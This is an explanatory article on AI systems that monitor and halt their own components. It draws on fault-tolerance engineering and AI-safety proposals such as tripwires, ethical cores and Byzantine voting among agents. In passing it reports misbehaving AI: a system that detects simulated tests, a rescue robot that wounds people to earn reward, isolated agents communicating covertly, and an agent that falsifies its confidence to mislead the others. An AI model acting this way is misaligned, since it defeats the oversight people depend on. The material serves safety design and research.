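# AI systems that monitor their own components and halt them when they behave abnormally

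## What it means for an AI system to distrust its own parts

Many AI systems consist of several parts that pass work to one another, for example a language model that makes plans, a search program, a store of notes and a program that sends e-mail. Designers usually try to make each part reliable and then rely on it. They can instead assume that any part may be faulty, and build the system to monitor its own parts and stop any part as soon as it behaves abnormally.

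These systems work in four steps. First, a monitor observes a component, which is any part of the system that can stop while the rest keeps running. The monitor then checks whether the component's behaviour is an anomaly, a departure from a recorded or specified norm. If it is, the system halts the component, either by stopping it or by cutting off its influence on the rest of the system. Finally, the system recovers, which may mean restarting the component or handing its work to a fallback, a simpler or more trusted component. A dashboard that only records anomalies doesn't fit this design because it halts nothing, and neither does a timer that restarts a server every night, because it doesn't check for anomalies.

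The steps have a precedent in fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that keeps a computer's results correct while some of its parts are failing. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) describes how such a machine handles a faulty part once it has detected an error. The machine diagnoses the fault's location and type, then isolates the part so that it no longer contributes to the service. It then switches in a spare or gives the work to healthy parts, and finally updates its records to match the new arrangement. The last step also matters in AI systems, because a planner with no record that the search program has been removed will keep calling it.

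### A research assistant with four components

An AI research assistant that answers questions about medicines might have four parts. A planner splits the user's question into steps. A retriever finds documents, a memory keeps findings and instructions from one step to the next, and a tool caller runs code, edits files and sends e-mail. The system can stop each part separately.

| Component | Example of a fault | What a monitor could notice | What the assistant loses during a halt |
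|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A flaw from training that makes it widen its task | Steps nobody asked for, such as opening a colleague's private files | Nearly everything, since the other components get no new instructions |
| Retriever | A damaged search index | Papers about the wrong drug | New evidence; it can still work from what the memory holds |
| Memory | No check on where a note comes from | A stored "instruction" that the user never gave, copied from a hostile web page | Continuity; it repeats searches and asks the user the same things again |
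| Tool caller | A bug that ignores confirmations | The same e-mail going out again and again | All effects on the outside world; it can still write a draft |

Halting different components causes different kinds of disruption, some more severe than others. Halting the planner is close to shutting down the whole assistant, and the user notices at once. Halting the retriever can go unnoticed, because the planner may fill the gap with what the language model learned in training, and the answer then looks as well sourced as before. Halting the tool caller does little harm if it has not yet touched a folder, but if it has already moved half the files, somebody has to sort out the mess.

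### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, "fault", "error" and "failure" are nearly interchangeable, but engineers distinguish between them, and the design of a self-monitoring system depends on the difference. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

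In the research assistant, the damaged index is a fault. It stays dormant until a search touches the damaged entries and a wrong paper enters the retriever's results, which is an error. If the user then reads the wrong dose, the assistant has failed. Halting has to happen between the error and the failure, and that interval is sometimes short.

Whether an event is a failure or a fault also depends on which level of the system is being considered. When the retriever returns the wrong paper, the retriever has failed but the assistant has not. For the planner, the paper is an external fault. The taxonomy treats every component as a system of smaller components, down to whatever level the designer chooses to examine, so the failure of a small part becomes a fault in the larger system. Many errors never cause the larger system to fail. The planner may discard the wrong paper as irrelevant, and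 then a halt would not have helped the user, even though the retriever's state would have justified it.

Correct behaviour is harder to define for an AI system than for an adder circuit. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's intended function, and they allow that the written specification may be wrong, sometimes in ways that people recognise only afterwards. Nobody has a complete specification of a good research plan, so a monitor for the planner will often have to compare the planner's behaviour with a record of its past behaviour instead. This comparison detects unusual behaviour rather than harmful behaviour, so the monitor could flag a planner that finds an unusually short but harmless route to the answer and miss one that has invented citations since its first day.

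A monitor can mistakenly halt a component that is working properly or leave a faulty one running. Avižienis and colleagues call the corresponding failures of any detecting mechanism false alarms and unsignaled failures. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but causes more false shutdowns, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. The monitor can also break down like any other part, so the machinery that tolerates faults needs protection against them too. Avižienis and colleagues therefore call fault tolerance recursive.

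A monitor can observe some things from outside a component, such as its messages, timing and power use. In a neural network, it can also observe activations, the numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output. These are part of the component's internal state, so they may contain an error before the first word of the answer appears. But they are unlabelled, and the monitor needs a way to relate them to behaviour before it can judge them.

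### Filters, refusals, self-correction and off-switches

Some familiar safeguards resemble this design but are not instances of it. A filter on final outputs blocks an unacceptable answer after every component has done its work, and it leaves all of them running for the next request. A check on the tool caller's outgoing e-mails is a borderline case. If it only blocks individual messages, it is a filter in the middle of the system, but if it suspends the tool caller after the third blocked message, it is a monitor that halts a component.

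A refusal comes from the model itself. Training has made certain answers unlikely, so the same network that could have produced the harmful text produces an apology instead, and no separate monitor is there to catch a fault in that network. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 discussion post about a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a borderline case. The reader wanted an AI to learn to associate forbidden subjects with fear, which is close to training for refusal. The reader also proposed checking the AI's thoughts and briefly halting the connected areas of processing whenever a forbidden subject registered above a threshold, while all other thinking continued. Of these features, only the threshold and the local halt belong to the four-step design.

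Avižienis and colleagues distinguish error handling, which removes errors from a system's state, from fault handling, which keeps the faulty part from producing more of them. A model that rereads its answer and corrects a date is doing only error handling, and the network that makes the correction is the one that made the mistake. Rollback, the return to a saved earlier state, is harder to classify. Suppose a monitor stops the planner, discards its last ten steps and restarts it from the saved state. The planner still has whatever flaw it had before, but this counts as a halt because something other than the planner stopped it. Rollback is a sensible response to faults that come and go. If the same error returns after the restart, the fault is probably lasting and the planner should stay out of service.

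With an off-switch, a person does the observing, the judging and the halting. Fault-tolerance engineers draw a similar line when they reserve the word "maintenance" for repairs that need an outside agent. One borderline case is a list of principles that a reader contributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had asked the readers of an online forum for principles of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. On this list, the AI automatically pauses its plans and notifies its operators if its instructions are unclear or if it recognises a flaw in its own design, and a person decides whether it resumes. Whether this is the four-step design depends on what triggers the pause. If the planner has to report itself, a fault in the planner can suppress the report. If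 a separate monitor triggers the pause, the list describes a coarse version of the design in which the whole AI is one component.

### Where the idea comes from in AI safety

Bostrom's book lists automatic shutdown among its control methods. *Superintelligence 13* summarises his "tripwires" as tests that developers run without the system's knowledge and that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Much of the later research dealt instead with the off-switch, particularly how to keep a learning system from resisting it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on learning methods in which being interrupted does not teach a system to avoid interruption. Mark Riedl proposed a "big red button" that diverts the system into a simulated world, where its actions cannot do harm.

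In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz accept that emergency stop buttons for AI systems may work, but ask when anyone would press them. Proposals for these buttons include no way to detect that something has gone wrong. If operators wait until the system visibly misbehaves, it will already have done some damage. To act earlier, they need to see how the system is reaching its decisions.

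Their alternative is a layer of software beneath the AI system, which they call an ethical core and which the system can neither read nor alter. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated environment to the real one, copies the running system and starts the copy in the simulation while the original keeps working. The copy then faces a scenario with a known right answer. The core deletes the copy if it passes. If it fails, the core stops the original as well, once a small shutdown program has taken over the sensors and motors and can bring the machine to an orderly state. In one of their examples, a rescue robot gets credit for each wounded person it reports and learns to wound people in order to report them. The core could detect this behavior in simulation before the robot hurt anyone.

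The paper sketches an architecture and reports no experiment. The design works only if the copy cannot tell the simulation from the world, and Arnold and Scheutz mention Volkswagen, whose engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. They also write that diagnosis may be more about finding and correcting the actual flaw than about switching a system off. But their core treats the AI as a black box, so it cannot locate the flaw and halts the entire system, which means it would shut down the research assistant over a damaged index.

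The replies to Yudkowsky's 2022 challenge come closer to describing a system that monitors itself continuously. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen principles in about forty minutes. The eighth is "external watchdogs", small and fast systems outside the AI that react to out-of-distribution behaviour (behaviour unusual for that AI). In his one-line entry, Kulveit does not specify what a watchdog should measure.

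Another contributor to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, drawing on the engineering of safety-critical machines, proposed that simple microprocessors cut the AI's power if it started to babble, if it kept asking for information after several denials, or if its power consumption fluctuated strangely. They would also cut power if a monitoring device failed to report. The AI would run on three identical processors, and any disagreement between their messages would restart it. None of these steps would involve a person. The contributor also rejected using a second advanced AI as a watchdog, because it makes little sense to distrust one advanced AI and trust another.

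John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, put halting at the top of his list of design principles: "If there’s any potential problem at all, throw an error and shut down." He also wanted systems to fail informatively, giving as much legible detail as possible about the cause. Both principles are meant to give designers another try after a first mistake. Wentworth applied the halting rule to conflicts between principles as well. When what a user says differs from what the user means, the system should raise an error rather than choose between them. He meant these principles for designers and warned that some would be dangerous as goals for the system itself. One possible danger is that a system whose goal was to report many errors could cause errors in order to report them.

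Wentworth admitted that a system built on all his principles would probably do nothing directly useful, at least at first. He accepted this because every informative error would leave the designers less confused. He also saw a risk that designers who keep revising a system until it stops failing will select for failures that do not show. Doing nothing useful may be acceptable for a research prototype, but the user of the research assistant wants a summary by the afternoon, and on a strict reading of "any potential problem" one odd search result would end the session. Separate components make the rule easier to follow, because the assistant can halt its retriever and still deliver a draft from what it has already found, with a note that the search is incomplete.

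## Watchdog timers and modules that stop at their first error

One of the simplest monitors is the watchdog timer, a counter that runs down towards zero while a component works. The component's program regularly sends a signal that returns the counter to its starting value. If a crash or an endless loop stops the signals, the counter reaches zero, and the timer resets the component or puts the machine into a safe state, in which it can stay for a while without causing harm. For a machine with a motor, that usually means cutting power to the motor. The timer detects only missing signals, so it needs no information about what the program is computing.

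Many microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside machines, have a built-in watchdog. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* advises engineers not to rely on it alone, because a defect in the chip can disable both the program and the watchdog. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and guard against it by putting the watchdog on a separate chip with its own clock. One spacecraft project had planned an independent watchdog but lacked the resources to build it. According to NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997), a software update sent to that spacecraft in flight left out the patch for a defective countdown timer. The thrusters kept firing after they should have shut down, and the mission ended.

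### Asking more of the signal

A signal that arrives before the deadline shows little more than that the program reached the line of code that sends it. A program that skips half its work can still send the signal on time. A windowed watchdog catches some of these cases by also treating a signal that comes too early as a fault, but it can't detect whether the parts of the program ran in the right order. To check the order, engineers have each routine add a marker to a list, and the program sends its signal only if the list is correct.

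The industrial safety standard IEC 61508-2 limits the diagnostic coverage (roughly, the share of failures detected) that a manufacturer may claim for each technique. The limit is low for a simple watchdog, medium for a windowed one and high for a combination of timing and order checks. For designs outside the standard, Analog Devices says that only tests with deliberately inserted faults can validate a coverage claim.

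A challenge-and-response watchdog makes the component it monitors do a calculation. Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes one in a chip that drives an electric motor on commands from a microcontroller. The driver chip issues a number, and the microcontroller calculates four answers from it. The microcontroller must return the first three in one time window and the fourth in the next. If all four are right, in order and on time, the driver chip lowers a failure count by one and issues a new number. If the microcontroller makes a mistake or doesn't answer, the driver chip raises the count and keeps the old number. Once the count reaches a preset limit, the driver chip can cut off the motor's power transistors. Even at its slowest settings, the watchdog takes at most about 0.6 seconds to detect a microcontroller that has stopped answering. If a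 fault spoils only every second round, the count may never reach the limit, because each good round cancels a bad one.

Engineers who need less coverage can store the 64 possible answers in a table for the microcontroller to look up, but a right answer then no longer shows that its arithmetic works. Even a calculated answer is evidence only about that one calculation, and the microcontroller may still be getting the motor's speed wrong.

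### Timers that run for days

Spacecraft carry a watchdog with a much longer timeout. NASA's *Onboard Systems* describes the command-loss timer, which resets to a preset value, for example a week, whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the lack of commands as a sign that the receiver or a related part has failed and tries spare hardware.

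The Cassini probe to Saturn had a cautious command-loss response, which Morgan describes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. It first switched off non-essential equipment and pointed the main antenna at the Sun, then waited 15 hours so that the operators could try to make contact. If they failed, it swapped radio units in stages, with pauses of five to seven hours between them, and finally swapped the main computer. It repeated this sequence until a command got through. Cassini's other fault responses switched themselves off after their last step, to keep a false alarm from triggering them endlessly. The command-loss response kept running because the spacecraft would be lost if it gave up on contact.

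A broken antenna on Earth could also cause the silence, in which case every part Cassini swapped out was healthy. The order and timing of the steps limit the harm, because the early steps are easy to reverse and the long pauses give people time to fix the antenna.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

A few days after the Mars Pathfinder lander began work on the surface in July 1997, its computer started resetting. In *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, Jones (1997) passed on an explanation he had heard at a conference. Eight days later, Glenn Reeves, who had led the lander's software team, sent out a first-hand account correcting some of the details.

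*What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) reports that a single processor ran all the lander's programs, or tasks, and that urgent tasks could interrupt less urgent ones. The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. A scheduling task set up each exchange, and a distribution task handed out the data that came back. In every cycle, each checked that the other had finished. Both had very high priority, while the task that handled the weather instruments had low priority.

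The high-priority distribution task and the low-priority weather task shared a lock, which is software that lets only one task at a time use a resource. The weather task took the lock, but several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it released the lock. The distribution task then woke with new weather data to deliver and had to wait. The weather task couldn't release the lock until it ran again, and the medium-priority tasks were using the processor. When the scheduling task woke to set up the next exchange, it detected that the distribution task had missed its deadline and raised an error that reset the computer. Engineers use the term priority inversion when a low-priority task delays a high-priority one in this way.

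Jones attributed the reset to a watchdog timer. Reeves wrote that the scheduling task did the checking, but in both accounts a missed deadline triggered the reset. The reset restarted all the hardware and software and cancelled the rest of the day's commands, which had to wait until the next day. Jones wrote that each reset lost data, whereas Reeves wrote that the data already collected survived.

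The check had correctly found that the distribution task was late, but the task itself was not at fault. The fault was a setting on the lock, so resetting the computer ended the delay without removing its cause. To find the cause, the engineers needed a record of what the tasks had been doing. The flight software included a tool that logged such events, but it produced more data than the lander could send to Earth, so the team repeated the lander's activities in the laboratory with the tool running. Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* that they reproduced the reset, traced it to priority inversion and identified the likely fix in less than 18 hours. They turned on priority inheritance, which lets a task that holds a lock run at the priority of the task waiting for it, so that it can finish and release the lock. The setting affected every lock of that type, and the team tested the change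 extensively before sending it to Mars.

The engineers had seen the problem before the landing but couldn't reproduce it. They gave it a lower priority than the landing software, partly because they knew a reset would recover the spacecraft. Reeves defends that choice, saying "We had our priorities right." The decision was reasonable with the landing approaching, but it also shows how a dependable reset can make it easier to put off finding the cause.

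### Processors that halt before an error gets out

A watchdog responds after a component stops signaling, and by then the component may have sent out wrong results. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a processor halts on any internal failure before the effects of the failure become visible.

A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines such a processor by three properties. The first is halt on failure, which means the processor stops instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see. The second is failure status, which means any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted. The third is stable storage, the part of the processor's memory that survives every failure and stays readable to the others, so one of them can continue the unfinished work. The processor loses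 everything outside stable storage when it fails.

Real processors have none of these properties, so Schneider builds a fail-stop processor out of ordinary ones. These may have Byzantine faults, in which a processor can do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. To tolerate one fault, the design uses two processors that run the same program and three that each keep a copy of the stable storage. The program's results become visible only through that storage.

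To store a result, both program processors send a request to all three storage processors. Because a faulty sender could send them different requests, the storage processors first use a procedure called Byzantine agreement to determine what each sender requested. If the two requests match, the storage processors save the result. If the requests differ or one is missing, they leave the data unchanged, set a variable called "failed" to true and order both program processors to halt. Any other processor can read that variable to detect the failure. A processor that reads the stored data accepts a value only if at least two of the three copies contain it.

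To tolerate *k* faults, the design needs *k* + 1 program processors and 2*k* + 1 storage processors. With at most *k* faults, at least one program processor works correctly, and its request will conflict with any wrong one. Most of the storage copies will also be correct. The total is 3*k* + 2 processors (the paper prints 3*k* + 1), or five for one fault and eight for two. Several fail-stop processors can share the same storage processors if these are fast enough. An application that needs ten fail-stop processors and one spare would need 55 ordinary processors without sharing and 25 with it.

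When two requests differ, the storage processors can't determine which one is wrong, so they halt both senders. If only one sender was faulty, halting the other is a false shutdown. Schneider reduces the harm by having halted processors run diagnostic tests and return to service if they pass. He concedes that the design is an approximation, because *k* + 1 faults can defeat it and no finite amount of hardware can rule out that many faults. He also says it may be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications.

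Schneider's proof requires that healthy processors running the same program make identical requests at the same time on synchronised clocks. But two copies of a language model often word the same correct plan differently, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. An exact comparison would then halt both copies although neither is faulty. Comparing only a few fixed fields, such as the drug name and the dose, would avoid many of these halts, but it would not catch a shared training flaw that leads both copies to the same wrong dose.

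### From 20,000 copies to two

The computer engineer Jim Gray worked at Tandem, a company that sold fault-tolerant machines to businesses. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) compares Tandem's approach with an early analysis by the mathematician John von Neumann, who calculated that a machine built from unreliable parts would need duplication by a factor of 20,000 to run for 100 years between failures. Electronic systems in Gray's time achieved very high availability with a factor of two.

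Von Neumann's parts were less reliable than transistors, but Gray attributes the main difference to structure. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine. Tandem divided its machines into modules and made each one fail-fast, meaning it either worked properly or stopped. A module that stops cleanly does not corrupt the others, and its partner can take over within seconds.

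A simple calculation shows why two discs can be enough. Suppose each disc fails on average once every *M* hours and a repair takes *R* hours. One of the two will fail about every *M*/2 hours, and the chance that the other also fails during the repair is about *R*/*M*. The pair therefore loses its data about once every *M*²/(2*R*) hours. With 10,000 hours between failures and 24 hours for a repair, that is about 240 years. Gray estimated more than 1,000 years for discs rated above 10,000 hours. In the field, Tandem's pairs averaged over 5 million hours, or about 570 years. The calculation assumes that the discs fail independently and that a failed disc is easy to recognise. If a disc returned wrong data without any sign of trouble, its partner would not take over.

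Gray applied the same rule to software. A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops. Other modules detect the failure from this signal or from the absence of a regular "I am alive" message. His failure statistics suggest that the approach worked better for hardware than for software. Over seven months, customers with more than 2,000 Tandem systems reported 166 system failures. He excluded early failures of new products and failures of unpaired discs, then attributed 18 percent of the rest to hardware, 25 percent to software and 42 percent to administration, including operators' mistakes. He estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

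### Slow or dead

If a module sends no failure signal, the others can only judge from its silence whether it has failed. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg study networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. In such a network, waiting longer never proves that a component has crashed, because it may just be "very slow".

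They therefore study failure detectors that make mistakes, and describe them by their completeness, which concerns missed faults, and their accuracy, which concerns false alarms. Strong completeness means that every working component eventually suspects every crashed component permanently. Strong accuracy means that no component is suspected before it crashes. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can be complete by permanently suspecting everything or accurate by never suspecting anything.

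Since strong accuracy is difficult or impossible to achieve in many real systems, Chandra and Toueg also define weaker forms. One of them allows any number of early mistakes but requires that, from some moment on, no working component suspects another. A simple method achieves this in networks where delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one. Each component regularly sends a message that it is alive. If the message doesn't arrive in time, the detector suspects the component. If the message arrives later, the detector withdraws its suspicion and allows more time in future. After enough mistakes, the allowed time exceeds the real delays, but the detector then takes longer to react to a real crash.

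This method works in Chandra and Toueg's algorithms because a suspected component keeps working, and a mistaken suspicion can delay a decision but can't make it wrong. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs that removed a suspected component from its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. Every component the detector suspected did stop, so to the rest of the system it appeared never to make a mistake. But too many false suspicions could shut down the whole system, so Isis needed long waiting times, more than ten seconds in the version they describe.

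Like Isis, a system that halts its components may halt one that is only slow. Suppose the retriever in the research assistant usually answers in two seconds but sometimes needs ninety for a large archive. A thirty-second limit would halt it in the middle of a useful search, while a five-minute limit would keep the user waiting for a retriever that had crashed. A log that records only the timeout looks the same in both cases, so the designers can't count false shutdowns unless they also test the halted retriever.

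### What they would catch in the research assistant

The table shows three of these methods applied to the assistant: a watchdog timer on each component, fail-fast checks inside each component, and a comparison between two copies of a component.

| Fault | Watchdog timer | Fail-fast checks | Two copies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever crashes | Catches it | Miss it, since the checks crash too | Catches it if one copy still runs |
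| The planner repeats one search without end | Misses it if every step restarts the countdown | Catch it if one of them counts repeated searches | Misses it if both copies do the same |
| The tool caller receives a malformed e-mail address | Misses it | Catch it | Misses it if both copies receive the same address |
| The damaged index supplies a paper about the wrong drug | Misses it | Catch it if one compares the drug names | Misses it if both copies use that index |
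| The planner misreads a dose | Misses it | Miss it if the wrong dose is plausible | Catches it if only one copy misreads it |

Watchdog timers can miss a planner that is stuck in a loop. Suppose the user asks the planner to find a trial in children that nobody has run. The planner searches for it, finds nothing, rewords the query and searches again. Every step ends normally and restarts the countdown. A windowed watchdog would not halt the planner, because each step takes the usual time. A check on the order of steps would also pass, because searching, reading and planning follow each other as they should. The planner could also solve any arithmetic challenge. The designers could instead restart the countdown only when the planner makes progress, for example when it adds a new source to its notes. But the planner could then keep restarting the countdown by adding irrelevant papers, and the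 watchdog would halt it if it spent an hour on a difficult paper.

A fluent wrong answer is harder to catch. When a value has the wrong type or a file is missing, a conventional program often stops because the programming language raises an exception, a signal that normal execution can't continue. A language model that writes "500 mg" where the source has "50 mg" raises no exception, because its output is still ordinary text. Designers can add checks for particular mistakes, such as whether each cited paper exists or whether the dose lies within a published range. An answer that cites a real paper but gives a plausible dose the paper doesn't support would pass both checks. To catch that error, another check would have to compare the dose with the paper.

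## Redundant modules that outvote a faulty one

Schneider's fail-stop design halts both copies of a component when they disagree. A system with a third copy can instead keep working by using the answer that two of the three share. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes an aircraft-control computer that works this way. Several processors run each critical task. A processor that needs the result usually reads three copies from different memories and takes the value that at least two of them share, so one faulty processor can't pass its error on to the next task.

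The processors also have to keep their clocks in step, and a simple vote among three is not enough to do this. In the traditional method, each clock reads the other two and sets itself to the median of the three times. Suppose clock A is two seconds past noon, clock B is exactly at noon and clock C is faulty (real differences would be far smaller). C shows A a time three seconds past noon but shows B a time one second before noon. A then has readings of 0, 2 and 3 seconds, and B has −1, 0 and 2. Each clock's own time is the median, so neither adjusts, and the two healthy clocks slowly drift apart until the computer fails. Wensley and colleagues report that no method can protect three clocks against every fault of this kind, and they give one that works for four.

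### Why three generals fail and four succeed

Clock C has a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a puzzle that Lamport, Shostak and Pease set in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
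- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

In a computer, the commander is the part that supplies an input, the lieutenants are the modules that use it, and the traitors are the faulty parts. If the generals send ordinary messages, whose contents the sender fully controls, a solution exists only when more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Coping with *m* traitors therefore takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

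Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the second condition requires him to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received directly, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things, which violates the first condition.

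With a third lieutenant, voting can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three orders he holds. If no order has a majority, he retreats. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two copies of the true order and at most one false order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they hold the same three orders and reach the same decision.

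The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors. Then three generals could each play the parts of *m* of them, and a single traitor among the three would control only *m* parts. The three could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Larger groups also need many more messages. Sending one order takes 9 messages among four generals, but 156 among the seven needed to cope with two traitors.

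Signed messages make the problem easier, because if nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the lieutenants can show each other what they received. A commander who has signed both "attack" and "retreat" reveals himself as the traitor. Both lieutenants then apply the same rule to the same pair of orders, so three generals can cope with one traitor. But a signature shows only who sent a message. If the research assistant's retriever signs a wrong dose and sends it to every module, they will all agree on the wrong dose.

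### Quorums that overlap

Engineers usually write *f* for the number of faulty modules a system should tolerate. Many systems act once a fixed number of modules, called a quorum, support the same answer. Two requirements determine the size of the quorum.

First, the system can't wait for every module, because the *f* faulty ones may never answer, so with *n* modules the quorum *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Second, any two quorums must share a healthy module. A healthy module doesn't support two conflicting answers, so this overlap prevents both from passing. Two groups of *q* modules share at least 2*q* − *n* modules, which must be at least *f* + 1 to guarantee a healthy one. Substituting *q* = *n* − *f* gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 modules, the quorum is 2*f* + 1.

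To tolerate one faulty module, a system needs four modules and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at most one of these is faulty. With three modules and a quorum of two, two groups may share only one module. If that module is faulty, it can vote for a dose of 50 mg in one group and 500 mg in the other, and both doses will pass.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems on these numbers. They argue that safeguards inside a single model are too easy to bypass. Instead, at least 3*f* + 1 models or agents would receive the same input, and the system would act only on an answer that a quorum supports. The modules should differ in architecture, training data, hardware and vendor, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

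In one example, deVadoss and Artzt use five modules to tolerate one fault and suggest acting when three or four agree. Only four is safe against a module that sends different messages to different partners, because two groups of three among the five may share only one module, and that one may be faulty.

The design must also isolate the modules, so that a faulty one can influence the others only through its vote. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another.

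### Removing a module that keeps losing

Voting keeps a faulty module's wrong answer out of the result but leaves the module running. In the aircraft computer that Wensley and colleagues designed, each processor also records any disagreement among the copies it reads, and a program called the global executive uses these records to identify the faulty unit. The global executive itself runs on several processors, which vote on its results. It treats a unit as faulty only after several errors, so a brief electrical disturbance doesn't take a processor out of service. It then reassigns the faulty processor's tasks to others.

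deVadoss and Artzt suggest a similar supervisor for AI systems, which would isolate or restart a module that deviates from the others too often. A module that sorts single images can rejoin with the next image. A planner would first need the current plan from the others, so the modules must also agree on that plan as it changes.

A four-module system that isolates one module has three left, too few to tolerate another Byzantine fault, so it must soon restart the isolated module or bring in a spare. Wensley and colleagues assume in their reliability calculation that a second failure while the computer is reassigning tasks would bring down the whole system, so they try to keep that period very short.

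Voting also changes what counts as an anomaly, because each module is judged against the answer most modules give at that moment. If the majority is wrong, the supervisor records an error against the module that was right, and it will halt that module after enough such errors.

### Four votes for a plastic bag

deVadoss and Artzt illustrate their design with a self-driving car that has five decision modules. Four of them classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, and the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The majority wins and the car continues. In their example, the object really is a bag, so the vote prevents a needless stop. But the car has only the five votes to go on, and they would be the same if the object were a person whom four modules had failed to recognise.

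When four modules report a bag and one reports a person, the car's decision to continue should depend on whether the modules err independently. Suppose a bag and a person are equally likely beforehand and each module is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The vote for a person cancels one vote for a bag, and the other three make the odds 19³, or 6,859 to 1, in favour of a bag. If the four modules that report a bag share one camera and always give the same answer, they count as only one vote. The odds are then even, and the car should brake.

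Majority voting also ignores how bad each mistake would be. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake even when the odds are 6,859 to 1 that the object is a bag. Adding Byzantine agreement would not change this. Lamport and colleagues write that their solution can only make all processors use the same input value, and a faulty sensor may still supply a meaningless one.

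Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two older systems that stop when their programs disagree. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely with backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on. A car that can slow down safely has one too, so it could brake on a single vote and accept more needless stops.

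### Experiments with language-model agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a group of seven language-model agents can reach the right answer when six are faulty. The theorem allows only two faulty modules out of seven.

The method attaches a confidence score to every answer. The score is either the agent's own stated confidence or the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and is trained to predict whether an answer is correct. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score than its own, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. On mathematics problems, only the one healthy agent of seven answered correctly at first, so average accuracy was 14%. It rose to 100% when all seven agents could exchange messages and the probe supplied the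 scores.

The faulty agents in these experiments were mostly weaker models. In the preliminary tests, for example, Zheng and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, they chose ten questions that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. The weak models often answered wrongly, but they followed the procedure and didn't falsify their scores.

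The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem covers faulty modules that may send anything, including false scores, and it requires agreement in every case. The generals also have no outside evidence about who is loyal. The probe provides that evidence, so one healthy agent with a high score can prevail over six with low ones. The method did much worse when agents stated their own confidence instead. On a task that tests whether models respond appropriately to safety-related questions, average accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% in the fully connected group, and it fell from 17% to 4% when all messages passed through a faulty agent.

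In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the method with an agent that falsified its confidence score. Their groups had four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions in a fully connected group, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before they exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards, because the honest agents adopted the answers of the adversary with the perfect score. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.3%.

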